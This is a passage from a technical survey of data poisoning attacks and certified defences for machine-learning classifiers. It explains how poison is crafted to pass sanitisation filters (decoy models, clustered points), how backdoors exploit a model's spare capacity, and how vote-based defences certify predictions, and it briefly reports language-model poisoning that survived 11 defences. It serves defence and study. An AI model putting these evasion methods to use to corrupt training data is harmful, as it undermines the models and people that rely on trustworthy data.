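A real defender has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. Suppose each class has 50 clean examples and the attacker adds 30 to one class, all at the same point. The estimated centre of that class moves 30/80, or 37.5%, of the way towards that point. This also rotates the line between the centres, so the slab filter measures distance in the wrong direction and accepts points it would otherwise have rejected.

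With η = 30%, such an attack raised the error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40%, and on Dogfish from 1% to 22%. According to the computed bounds, both datasets remained safe when η was at most 5%. In the case above, adding three examples would move the centre by less than 6% of the distance. The bounds are less rigorous here than for the oracle because the algorithm has to search over whole sets of poisoned examples, and part of that search relies on random sampling.

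The filter's weakness is that it uses an ordinary average, which could be replaced with a robust estimate such as the spectral filtering described earlier. Another option is to measure the centres on verified clean data. *SAGE* (2026) notes that current defences that do this assume between 100 verified examples and 20% of the training set. One of them, De-Pois, reports accuracy falling from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrinks from 20% towards 0.5%. Methods that assume neither verified examples nor trustworthy labels tend to discard a lot of clean data along with the poison.

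### Attacks built to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters, each of which removed 5% of every class. Two were the sphere and slab filters with estimated centres. The other three removed, respectively, examples far from their nearest neighbours, examples with a high loss, and examples poorly described by the data's main directions of variation.

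The attacks got past the last three filters mainly by putting the poisoned examples close together. Each example in a tight cluster has near neighbours, however far the cluster is from the other data. The cluster can also create its own main direction in the data, and the model is more likely to fit many similar examples than a single odd one. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering barely limits the attacker. For support vector machines and logistic regression with a fixed, convex feasible set, an attacker who can induce a model with some set of poisoned examples can induce the same model with copies of just two points, one for each class.

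Clustering the poisoned points doesn't help them pass the sphere and slab filters, because 3% poison hardly moves the class centres. The attacks instead searched for the most damaging points these filters would accept.

The best attacks also used decoy models. A decoy has a high test error but fits the clean training data fairly well, so a little poison can make it the learner's best choice. The attacker finds one by training on the clean data together with mislabelled test examples, then looks for poison that leads ordinary training to the decoy. Since the decoy fits the poison, a filter that removes high-loss examples keeps the poison. This filter limited the error on the Enron spam dataset to 10% when attacks didn't use decoys, but attacks with decoys caused an error of at least 23.7% under every filter.

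With 3% poison, the strongest attack on each dataset had these results against whichever filter worked best:

| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | Almost unchanged |

One of the attacks raised the Enron error to 17% in 27 seconds. Stronger regularisation often made things worse, even though it limits the weights, because the model then fitted the clean data less well.

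The attacker in these experiments had considerable advantages, since he knew the test set and the exact training procedure. When the defender used a different loss function or trained for only a single pass, only the high-loss filter greatly reduced the damage.

These results are consistent with the 2017 bound, which applies only to a particular dataset and pair of filters and does not show that filtering works in general. The bound was low for the two image datasets, where the new attacks did the least damage, and high for the two text datasets, where they did the most. The rise to 8% on Dogfish is also compatible with it, because the 2018 experiments used looser filters, and a looser filter has a larger feasible set and therefore a higher bound. Those experiments ran each filter separately and removed 5% of the data, whereas the 2017 paper illustrates its combined filters with thresholds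 that exclude 30% of the clean data.

Koh and colleagues didn't attack *Sever*, which looks for coordinated groups of examples rather than isolated ones. Draganov, Dur and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that filtering can fail for language models even when the defender knows exactly how the attacker made the poison. Their attack survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

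### Which data are hard to poison

Some datasets resist poisoning even without a filter. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains most of the difference between datasets by how far apart the classes are, how much each class varies, and how much room the attacker has to place poisoned points. It measures all three along the direction in which a classifier trained on clean data separates the classes.

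The best possible attack can be worked out for two equally common classes on a line. Each class follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, with the negative class centred at −2 and the positive class at 2. The learner minimises hinge loss with its weight restricted to 1 or −1, so it chooses only where to put the boundary and which side to call positive. On clean data the boundary is at 0 and the error is 2.28%. The attacker can add 3% poison anywhere between −u and u, and the best attack places it only at −u and u, with the wrong labels.

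If u = 4, the attacker can push the boundary sideways by at most about 0.12, which raises the error to 2.36%. If u = 100, he can put half of his examples at each end. With the sides the right way round, the poison then has an average loss of 101, which adds 0.03 × 101 = 3.03 to the clean loss of 0.08, for a total of 3.11. With the sides reversed, the poison has no loss and the clean loss is 3.00. The learner reverses the sides because that gives the lower total, and it gets 97.7% of new examples wrong.

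The reversal becomes possible when u reaches about 96. If the class centres were at −0.5 and 0.5, about 27 would be enough. A small spread also limits the damage, because it leaves few clean examples near the boundary. With centres at −2 and 2 but a standard deviation of only 0.1, the attacker can move the boundary by 0.84, further than before, but this misclassifies almost no clean examples.

For linear classifiers in any number of dimensions, Suya and colleagues proved an upper bound with the same form as U for the model trained on clean data. They then ran the best known attacks on undefended support vector machines with 3% poison. In this table, separation is the distance between the class averages, and both ratios should be high when the data are hard to poison.

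| Dataset | Increase in error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ standard deviation | Separation ÷ width of feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The error on clean data is a poor predictor of vulnerability. It is 21.5% for Adult, which is hard to poison, and 2.9% for Enron, which is easy to poison. The ratios are much better predictors, although they rank the datasets only roughly and can't predict how much poisoning will increase the error. The evidence is a correlation across a few datasets, and Suya and colleagues don't claim to have shown that these properties cause the differences in vulnerability.

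Still, a defender could try to raise these ratios. Applying the sphere and slab filters to Enron raised the second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11 but left the first at 1.18, and the error under attack fell only from 34.8% to 28.8%. The filters limited where the attacker could place poisoned points but didn't move the classes apart. Better features can do both, as Suya and colleagues found when they trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from a series of neural networks. Deeper and longer-trained networks raised both ratios and made the attacks less effective. The networks had learned from clean data, so this protection requires a source of features that the attacker hasn't poisoned.

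## Attacks on a single prediction

An attacker who wants to get one particular email past a spam filter can use his whole corruption budget on the few training examples that matter for that email. He doesn't need to raise the filter's overall error.

Suppose a filter learns separately for each of ten senders whether to block their mail. Any combination of ten labels is possible, so the VC dimension is 10. One sender writes nearly all the mail, and the other nine write 0.09% each. In a training set of a million emails, each of the nine appears about 900 times. At η = 0.1% the attacker can corrupt 1,000 emails, enough to relabel all the mail from any one of the nine. An untargeted attack of this kind makes the filter wrong about only 0.09% of mail. If the learner uses brute-force search, no attack of this size can push the overall error much above 2η, or 0.2%. But an attacker who knows which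 email must get through can relabel the mail from that email's sender. Any email from the nine senders is therefore vulnerable to a targeted attack, and together these emails make up 0.81% of all mail.

### The rules of the game

Researchers call this instance-targeted poisoning. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe it as a game with five steps.

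1. The attacker chooses the distribution that the examples come from.
2. Chance picks a training set of n examples and one target example, independently, from this distribution.
3. The attacker sees both, including the target's correct label, and changes up to a fraction η of the training set.
4. The learner trains a model on the altered set without knowing the target.
5. The learner wins if the model labels the target correctly.

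The learner's error is its chance of losing. The attacker can prepare a different training set for each target, so no single model has to be wrong about all the vulnerable inputs. In the example, each attack affects only one of the nine senders.

To do well, a learner must be both accurate and stable. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* notes that the learner's error under attack is at least the larger of two quantities, the ordinary error and the share of inputs whose prediction the attacker can change, and at most their sum.

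### When the corrupted share shrinks

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) showed in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that, in the realizable setting, a learner under attack can still bring its error close to zero by collecting more data. This holds for any class that is learnable without an attack, as long as the corrupted fraction of the data shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

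One method trains on a small random subset of the data. If the attacker can change b of the n examples, the learner samples √(n/b) of the n. Suppose b is √n. With a million examples, the attacker changes 1,000 and the learner samples about 32, so the chance that any of the 32 is poisoned is at most about 3%. With a trillion examples, the learner samples 1,000 and the chance falls to at most 0.1%. As n grows, the subset grows and the chance that it contains poison shrinks, so the error goes to zero.

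This method fails if the attacker knows which examples the learner will pick. Gao and colleagues' other method trains models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. It works even if the attacker knows all the learner's random choices, and it gives a certificate for each prediction. However, the combined classifier may not belong to the original class. For example, a vote among linear classifiers usually isn't linear.

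If the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the data, the error can't always go to zero as the training set grows. Gao and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin.

Gao and colleagues also attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on real datasets. The methods with high ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable. They suggest that flexible models fit individual examples more closely, which makes it easier to cause them to misclassify one input. Two common ways of preventing overfitting, dropout on the inputs and a penalty on large weights, didn't help.

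### The best error when a perfect classifier exists

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* shows that, for a fixed fraction η of poisoned training examples, the best possible error in the realizable setting is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. If d = 10 and η = 0.1%, dη is 1%.

The example with ten senders shows why no learner can do better than this order. The attacker can replace everything the training set contains about the target's sender, and the labels of the other senders contain no information about this one. If the correct labels were chosen by coin tosses, the learner would be wrong at least half the time about mail from the nine senders. With d − 1 rare inputs, each making up a little less than η of the data, the same argument gives an error of order dη.

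To match this order, the learner splits the data into about 7ηn groups, trains a model on each group and has the models vote. With a million examples, that is 7,000 groups of about 143. The attacker's 1,000 changes can corrupt at most 1,000 models, or a seventh. That is too few to win a vote alone, so the attack succeeds only on inputs that many of the clean models also get wrong. Such inputs are rare, because with the best known learner the clean models have an average error of at most 7dη.

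The paper also gives a version that outputs a single linear classifier instead of a vote. Its error is of order d³η, where d is the number of features, so the guarantee is useless at d = 10 and η = 0.1%, where d³η = 1.

### Guessing a poisoned coin

The agnostic setting, where even the best classifier makes mistakes, is much harder. The simplest case has only one input, and its label is a coin toss. The learner sees n earlier tosses of the same coin and has to predict the next one. The attacker knows how the next toss will land and can change a fraction η of the earlier ones.

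Without an attack, the natural strategy is to predict whichever side came up more often. If the coin is fair and there are 10,000 earlier tosses, the number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000. When the next toss will be heads, the attacker turns up to 100 heads into tails, which is enough to make tails the majority about 98% of the time. Corrupting only 1% of the data therefore raises the learner's error from 50% to about 98%. More data makes this worse, because with a million tosses the attacker needs to change only 0.1% of them.

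Every deterministic learner has a similar weakness. As the coin's bias changes, the learner must switch from predicting tails to predicting heads. At some bias in between, it predicts heads on about half of all training sets and tails on the rest. Nearly every training set can then be turned into one that gives the wrong answer by changing a small multiple of √n examples.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that an attacker can make any deterministic learner err at least about twice as often as the best classifier. The learner's error approaches 100% when the best classifier is little better than guessing, as with the fair coin. The paper also describes a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best classifier's error, plus a term of order dη. A deterministic learner can therefore be useful if some classifier in the class is very accurate.

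The learner can solve the coin problem by using randomness. Suppose η = 0.1% and the learner secretly picks 1,001 tosses at random and predicts their majority. On average, one of these tosses is corrupted. Changing one toss alters the majority only if the other 1,000 are exactly tied, which happens about 2.5% of the time for a fair coin. The attack therefore raises the error from 50% to only about 52.5%.

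### Why the excess error can't be much smaller

A learner's excess error is its error minus that of the best classifier. For the coin, Chornomaz and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee an excess error of smaller order than √η, which is about 3.2% when η = 0.1%.

Suppose a learner predicts flips of a coin that lands heads between 46.8% and 53.2% of the time. At the top of this range, a learner that still predicts tails a quarter of the time has an excess error of about 1.6 percentage points, even without an attack. To avoid errors this large, its probability of predicting heads must rise from near 0 at the bottom of the range to near 1 at the top. The range contains about 32 steps of 0.2 percentage points, so the probability must rise by about 3 percentage points on at least one of them.

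The attacker chooses a coin in the middle of that step. If the target toss is heads, he changes 0.1% of the tosses to tails, and the data look like tosses of a coin at the bottom of the step. If it is tails, he does the opposite. The attack adds half the rise, about 1.6 points, to the learner's error. A learner that switches more gradually is less vulnerable to this attack but has a higher error at the ends of the range.

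A class with VC dimension d can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, so each of these inputs can act as a separate coin. Each coin appears in about n/d examples. If the attacker uses all his corruptions on the target's coin, he can corrupt a fraction dη of its tosses, which raises the forced excess error to order √(dη). He has to choose the coins' biases independently at random, because otherwise the learner might work out the target coin's bias from tosses of the others.

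Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem. Chornomaz and colleagues show that for every learner there is one fixed distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

### Choosing classifiers at random

Picking a small random subset works for the coin because a majority vote rarely depends on one toss. Other learners can be much less stable. A single empty email labelled as spam made the word-list learner block all mail.

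Chornomaz and colleagues instead use the whole training set but choose the classifier at random. For a finite class of m classifiers, the learner picks classifier h with probability proportional to

exp(−t × training error of h), where t = √(log m / η).

Designers of differentially private algorithms use the same rule. Changing a fraction η of the data changes any classifier's training error by at most η, so it changes the probability of choosing any given classifier by a factor of at most exp(2tη). A smaller t makes the choice more stable but favours accurate classifiers less strongly. The t in the formula balances these effects and gives an excess error of order √(η log m), provided there are enough examples.

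The coin example has two classifiers, "always heads" and "always tails". At η = 0.1%, t is about 26. If 55% of the tosses are heads, the learner picks "always heads" about 93% of the time, and the attacker can lower this by only about 0.3 percentage points. If exactly half are heads, the attacker can lower it from 50% to 48.7%.

Most useful classes are infinite, so the learner first needs a finite list of representatives. It takes a random subset of around √(d/η) examples and keeps one classifier for each way the class can label them. At d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the subset has about 100 examples, and the chance that it contains any poisoned examples is about 10%, the same order as √(dη). The list can have up to about 2 × 10¹³ classifiers, so this method isn't practical, but it shows that an excess error of order √(dη) is achievable, up to a logarithmic factor.

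With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the error is therefore of order 1% in the realizable setting, and the excess error is of order 10% in the agnostic one. These figures are rough because the constants in the proven upper and lower bounds are far apart. The realizable bounds put the best guaranteed error between 0.03% and 42%. In the agnostic setting, the lower bound on the excess error is about 0.3%, and the upper bound is above 100%. The upper bound falls below 50% only when dη is about one in a million or less.

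### Randomness that the attacker can see

A learner's randomness is private if the attacker must choose his changes without seeing it, and public if he sees it first. In the coin problem with a million tosses, the attacker can change 1,000 of them. If the randomness is public, he knows which 1,001 tosses the learner will use, so he can change all but one of those and control the prediction.

Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any learner with private randomness can be converted into one that has the same guarantee when its randomness is public. Public randomness is therefore better than none, even though a learner behaves deterministically once its random choices are known.

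The new learner draws a single random number r between 0 and 1. For a given training set and input, it computes the probability that the original learner would predict heads. It predicts heads if this probability is at least r, and tails otherwise. Suppose the probability is 50% on the clean data and the attacker can lower it to 47.5%. If r is 0.3, the prediction is heads whatever the attacker does. Knowing r helps the attacker only if r lies between 0.475 and 0.5, which happens 2.5% of the time. The error is still 52.5%, as it was with private randomness.

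The conversion relies on the attacker choosing the distribution before the learner draws r. If he could choose it afterwards, he could pick a coin bias at which this r makes the learner vulnerable, and the attack on deterministic learners would work again.

### Learners that may abstain

The learners above make few mistakes on average, but the user can't tell which predictions are wrong. Balcan and colleagues study learners that either abstain or return a prediction with a budget within which it is provably correct, provided the correct classifier belongs to the class.

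If the attacker changed at most k examples, the correct classifier makes at most k mistakes on the poisoned training set. So if all classifiers that make at most k mistakes on it give an input the same label, that label is correct.

In this example, each filter blocks every email with at least t links, and the training set has ten emails with each number of links from 1 to 10. The correct filter has t = 6, but the attacker has relabelled three of the 6-link emails as legitimate. The filter with t = 6 now makes 3 mistakes, the one with t = 7 makes 7, and the one with t = 5 makes 13. For each new email, the learner compares the best filter that blocks it with the best filter that passes it.

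| Links in the new email | Fewest mistakes if blocked | Fewest mistakes if passed | Prediction | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 | 3 | Legitimate | 42 |
| 5 | 13 | 3 | Legitimate | 12 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | Spam | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 27 | Spam | 26 |

Every filter that passes an 8-link email makes at least 27 mistakes. If the attacker changed at most 26 emails, the correct filter can't be one of these, so the email is spam. If the attacker had relabelled five of the 6-link emails, the filters with t = 6 and t = 7 would have made five mistakes each, and the learner would have abstained on 6-link emails. An attacker who stays within the stated budget can lower the learner's confidence but can't make the prediction wrong.

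The learner can find these numbers with any method that minimises training mistakes. To find the best filter that blocks a new email, it adds 101 copies of that email labelled as spam to the 100 training emails and trains as usual. The copies outnumber all the other examples, so the resulting filter must block the email. The learner then repeats this with the label "legitimate". Each prediction requires training twice, which is slow when minimising mistakes is hard. For linear classifiers with log-concave inputs, Balcan and colleagues give an efficient method that works against targeted malicious noise and builds on the algorithm of Awasthi, Balcan and Long.

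They also prove that no learner with this guarantee can be confident on more inputs. If another classifier disagrees with the correct one on at most a fraction 2η of the clean examples, the attacker can relabel half of the examples on which they disagree. Either classifier could then be the correct one, so the learner can't be confident on any input where they differ. In the example, the filters with t = 5 and t = 7 each differ from the correct one on 10% of the training emails. An attacker with a 5% budget can prevent a guaranteed answer on emails with 5 or 6 links, but not on the other 80%. An attacker with a 4% budget can't prevent a guaranteed answer on any email.

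The learner may be confident on fewer inputs when there are more features. Balcan and colleagues consider linear classifiers through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a ball in nine dimensions. They calculate that with 1% poisoned data and a large enough training set, the learner can still be confident on over 80% of inputs. The bound on the remaining share grows with the square root of the dimension.

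A defender who has only the poisoned data can check in advance how often attacks could force the learner to abstain. If at most a fraction η of the data is corrupted, then whichever examples the attacker corrupts, the learner will give a guaranteed answer on every input where all classifiers with training error up to 3η agree. With 3% corruption in the example, the filters with at most nine mistakes are t = 6 and t = 7, so the learner might abstain only on emails with 6 links.

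### Attacks that use only correct labels

An attacker may be able to change a prediction by adding only correctly labelled examples. Suppose a filter blocks emails above a certain size. The largest legitimate email in the training set is 40 kB and the smallest spam email is 60 kB, so the learner sets the threshold halfway, at 50 kB. The correct threshold is 51 kB, and the attacker wants to send a 52 kB spam email. If he adds a legitimate 50 kB email to the training set, correctly labelled, the threshold moves to 55 kB and the spam gets through.

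In 2021 Blum, Hanneke, Qian and Shao studied attackers who can add any number of correctly labelled examples, and analysed what share of inputs they can attack for various learners and classes. In the email example, the attacker can only affect emails between 40 and 60 kB, because every threshold that fits the original data lies in that gap. Correct examples can rule out some of these thresholds but can't make new ones fit. As the learner collects more honest data, the gap shrinks and fewer emails are vulnerable.

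Other classes can leave more room for attack. Suppose a mail service has 100,000 senders and at most one is a spammer. After seeing legitimate mail from half of them, the learner still has 50,000 possible rules that each block a different unseen sender. Each rule is wrong about at most two senders, but together they disagree about half of all senders. Whether an attacker can exploit this depends on how the learner chooses among the rules. A learner that answers only when all the rules fitting the data agree is safe from this kind of attack, because adding correct examples can only increase agreement.

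### Backdoors and spare capacity

Suppose the trigger for a backdoor attack is a phrase that never appears in honest mail. A filter that only counts links can't treat emails with the phrase differently, so an attacker can't give it this backdoor. But if the learner can also choose filters that "block emails with at least t links unless they contain this phrase", one of them fits all the honest mail and still passes any spam with the phrase. A single poisoned email, with 10 links, the phrase and a "legitimate" label, is enough to make this filter fit the data better than the correct one.

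Manoj and Blum (2021) explain backdoors as a use of a model's spare capacity to memorise. The honest data don't determine what the model outputs on inputs that contain the trigger, so the attacker can teach it wrong answers for them. A larger honest training set doesn't help if none of its examples contain the trigger.

The abstaining learner also depends on what the honest data contain. On clean data, it abstains on 10-link emails with the phrase, because filters with and without the exception fit equally well. If the attacker adds ten such emails labelled as legitimate, the learner predicts "legitimate" with a budget of nine. The guarantee still holds, because it covers at most nine changes and the attacker made ten, but a user who ignored the budget would let the spam through.

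## Splitting the training data and taking a vote

A single poisoned email can plant a backdoor in a spam filter that learns from all the data. If 1,000 filters each learn from a separate thousandth of the emails and then vote, that email reaches only one filter, so it changes at most one vote. The voting methods for targeted attacks in the previous section rely on this, mostly to prove what is possible in principle. Levine and Feizi had already made the approach practical for neural networks in 2020 with Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). To their knowledge, DPA gave the first certificates for individual predictions against an attacker who can insert and delete any training examples.

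### One example, one vote

DPA works in three steps.

1. Assign each training example to one of a fixed number of partitions, by a rule that depends only on that example.
2. Train a base model on each partition.
3. Give each new input the label that most base models choose.

For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of partitions and use the remainder as the partition number. With 1,200 partitions, an image whose pixels add up to 54,321 goes to partition 321. A rule based on an image's place in the list would be unsafe. If the first 50 images went to one partition and the next 50 to another, a new image at the front of the list would push one image across every boundary and change all the partitions.

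An attacker who knows the rule can adjust a few pixels to send his image to any partition. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the proof assumes that he picks the worst partitions. The certificate requires training to be repeatable, so the learner sorts the examples in each partition and fixes the random seed.

Suppose the attacker makes k changes, each an insertion or a deletion. At most k partitions change, so at most k votes do. The worst he can do with one vote is move it from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The prediction therefore can't change if

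votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1.

If ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order, a lead of 2k is enough whenever the winner comes before the runner-up.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on a photograph, with 621 for "cat", 250 for "dog" and the rest for other classes. The lead is 371, which is 2 × 185 + 1, so the certified radius is 185. After 185 hostile changes the vote could be as close as 436 to 435, and "cat" would still win. The certificate applies to the input as submitted, so it also holds for an input with a backdoor trigger.

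A replacement counts as two changes because the old and new versions of an image may belong to different partitions, so a radius of 185 covers only 92 replacements. Relabelling an image affects only one partition if the assignment rule ignores labels, as the pixel rule does.

### The original results

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits for training), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes) and 39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The median radius in this table is the number of changes at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

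| Dataset | Base models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius (insertions or deletions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With 3,000 partitions of MNIST, each model is trained on about 20 images and is wrong half the time, but the vote is right on 93.4% of test images. The wrong votes are spread over nine other digits, so the correct digit usually still gets the most votes.

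The radius can never exceed half the number of models, so a defender who wants large certificates needs many partitions. Each model then has less data and makes more mistakes, which shrinks the winning class's lead. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions still increased the certificates. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 partitions reduced accuracy and certificates, and with 1,000 partitions the vote was right less than half the time.

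At the time there was nothing to compare these figures with, but nine insertions are only 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, far below the 1% to 3% poisoned in the experiments on outlier filters.

### When the attacker can only change labels

In many datasets, the defender trusts the images but not the people who labelled them. Levine and Feizi's version for this case, SS-DPA, first learns features from all the images without using labels. Each base model then uses these features and only the labels in its own partition. SS-DPA assigns images to partitions by their position in a sorted list, which makes the partitions equal in size. This is safe here because the attacker can't add or remove images.

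With 1,000 partitions of CIFAR-10, each model has 50 labels and classifies 75.8% of test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for a model trained on about 50 images alone. The vote is 89.0% accurate and has a median radius of 392 label flips. On MNIST, with 3,000 partitions, the median is 645 flips. An earlier method that adds random noise to the labels had medians of 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST.

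In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi gave each of 13,007 training images of handwritten 1s and 7s its own partition. The images fall into two clusters, which the learner can find without labels, so the labels are only needed to decide which cluster is which. Each label counts as one vote, and an attacker has to flip enough labels to change the majority. The classifier is 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction is certified against 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels.

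The certificate holds only if the attacker cannot tamper with the images. If he can insert his own, he can influence the shared features and, through them, every base model.

### Overlapping partitions

The DPA certificate assumes that each poisoned example takes a vote away from the winner. But some of the models an attacker could poison already vote for the runner-up, so he gains nothing by poisoning them. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses this fact by training several models on each example.

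For instance, instead of splitting the data into 1,000 partitions, the learner can cut it into 4,000 smaller pieces and train 4,000 models on four pieces each. Every model still trains on a thousandth of the data. Each piece goes to four models, so a poisoned example can affect four votes out of 4,000, the same share as one in 1,000.

Suppose two of the four models that share a piece vote for the winner, one votes for the runner-up and one votes for a third class. If the attacker makes all four vote for the runner-up, the lead falls by two for each model that had chosen the winner, by one for the model that had chosen the third class, and by nothing for the model that had already chosen the runner-up. The total loss is five votes, whereas the DPA bound would be eight. The learner calculates this worst-case loss for every piece, adds up the k largest and checks that the lead is bigger than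 their sum.

At best, the models that share a piece would always split in the same proportions as the whole vote. For the cat photograph, one change would then reduce the lead by at most 1.371 votes per 1,000 instead of 2, and the certified radius would rise from 185 to 270. In practice the gain is smaller, because the split varies from piece to piece and the attacker picks the pieces where he can do the most harm. Wang and colleagues report that the share of certified test images rose by up to 3.05% on MNIST, 3.87% on CIFAR-10 and 4.77% on the traffic signs, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The method multiplies the number of models to train by the number of models that share each piece.

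Other defences train each model on a random sample of the data, which gives certificates that hold only with high probability.

### A second round between the top two classes

A model that votes for "horse" usually also scores "cat" and "dog" differently, but a plain vote ignores that information. *Run-Off Election* (2023) uses it by holding two rounds. In the first, each model votes for its highest-scoring class. In the second, each model votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. No model has to be retrained, so the method works with either disjoint or overlapping partitions.

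Suppose 100 models trained on disjoint partitions give 40 votes to "cat", 35 to "dog" and 25 to "horse". In a plain vote, "cat" leads by 5, which certifies the prediction against two changes. In the second round, 21 of the 25 "horse" models rank "cat" above "dog", so "cat" wins by 61 to 39. That lead of 22 would be enough to certify against ten changes.

The attacker can instead knock "cat" out in the first round. Moving eight votes from "cat" to "horse" is enough, since it leaves 32 for "cat", 35 for "dog" and 33 for "horse". He could also try to get "horse" into the run-off in place of "dog", but this takes many more changes if "cat" beats "horse" by 70 to 30. The certificate has to hold against all these attacks, so the radius is 7, which is still more than three times what the plain vote certifies.

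A run-off can't help when there are only two classes. It helps most when the votes are spread over several classes and most of the models that voted for a losing class rank the winning class second.

### Predicting numbers

If the models predict a number, such as a house price, the learner can't take a majority vote but can use the median of their predictions. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) that this turns the problem back into voting, because for any price, each model's prediction counts as a vote on whether the house is worth more or less.

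Suppose 201 models value a house, 151 of them between £190,000 and £210,000, 25 below that range and 25 above. To push the median above £210,000, an attacker needs 101 predictions above it, so he must change the predictions of 76 more models. Pushing the median below £190,000 also takes 76. The median therefore stays in the range for up to 75 insertions or deletions, and a narrower range would tolerate fewer. In their tests, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee the accuracy of up to half of the predictions with 1% of the training set corrupted, and of up to 30% with 4% corrupted.

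### Limits on time instead of number

An attacker with a script can add 100,000 examples almost as easily as 100, so a defence that assumes a limit on their number may offer little protection. Wang and Feizi's *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) instead proposes assuming a limit on how long an attack lasts, or on how long before training it began.

In a simple version of their defence, the learner trains a separate filter on each month's mail. If 35 monthly filters vote 25 to 10, the lead is 15, and an attack confined to any seven months can't change the result, however many emails the attacker sends in those months. The defender needs dates that the attacker can't forge, such as those the mail server records on arrival. The old data must also still be useful, which is doubtful for spam because it changes from year to year. An attacker who sends one bad email a month for three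 years could also reach every filter, although the ordinary count would be only 36 changes.

### Networks of linked items

Graph neural networks classify an item by its features and the items it is linked to. A typical task is to find the subject of a scientific paper from its words and citations. An attacker may change the labels of some papers or add and delete links. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, show that the DPA certificate also holds for graph neural networks, even when items depend on each other, provided that the rule for splitting the data assigns each item using only that item and data the attacker can't change. Here the trusted data are the papers' words. A label is assigned to a partition by the words of its paper, and a link by the words of both papers it connects.

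Simply splitting the data makes the models nearly useless, though, because these datasets are sparse. The citation network Cora-ML has 2,810 papers in seven subjects. If 40% of them have labels, 281 partitions get only four labels each, fewer than there are subjects. With 80 partitions, accuracy falls to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single network trained on everything. Splitting the links is no better, because above about 50 partitions hardly any papers are still connected, and the vote is less accurate than an ordinary network that uses only the papers' words. False links can't affect such a network, so a certificate for anything less accurate has no value.

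Gosch and colleagues fill in missing labels or links within each partition. To add labels, they pass the known ones along the links to neighbouring papers, train a model on the result, and add its most confident predictions. If the links are under attack, they add new ones between papers that a first model puts in the same subject. No information passes between partitions, so a poisoned item still affects only one vote. Accuracy returns to roughly 70% to 80%, with far larger certificates than before.

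The method depends on linked papers usually sharing a subject, and adding links is too slow for the largest network tested, which has 169,343 papers. On the small datasets, which allow only about ten partitions, hardly any predictions are certified against even one change when an attacker can falsify both labels and links.

### The lethal dose conjecture

DPA tolerates about nine changes on CIFAR-10 and 500 on MNIST, although the datasets are of similar size. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) offers a general explanation for such differences. The conjecture is that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately and N are available, the largest number of poisoned examples any learner can tolerate is of order N/n.

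One half of this follows from voting. The learner splits the data into about N/n partitions of n examples each, so most of the models are accurate and the attacker has to corrupt a fixed share of them. The experiments fit this well. The median radius was largest with 20 images per model on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. N/n is therefore 3,000 for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10, and the median radius is about a sixth of N/n in both cases. For the 1s and 7s, a single label is enough to tell which cluster is which, so N/n equals the size of the training set, and the attacker has to control nearly half of the examples.

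The other half of the conjecture, that no learner can do much better, is harder to prove. It holds when the learner has to memorise separate facts. In the earlier example with ten senders, one of the rare senders wrote 0.09% of the mail, so a learner needs about 1,100 emails to expect one from him. A training set of a million has about 900 of his emails, which is N/n, and an attacker who relabels all of them leaves the learner no evidence about him. Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for tasks of this kind and a few other simple ones, but not for image classification or for learning in general.

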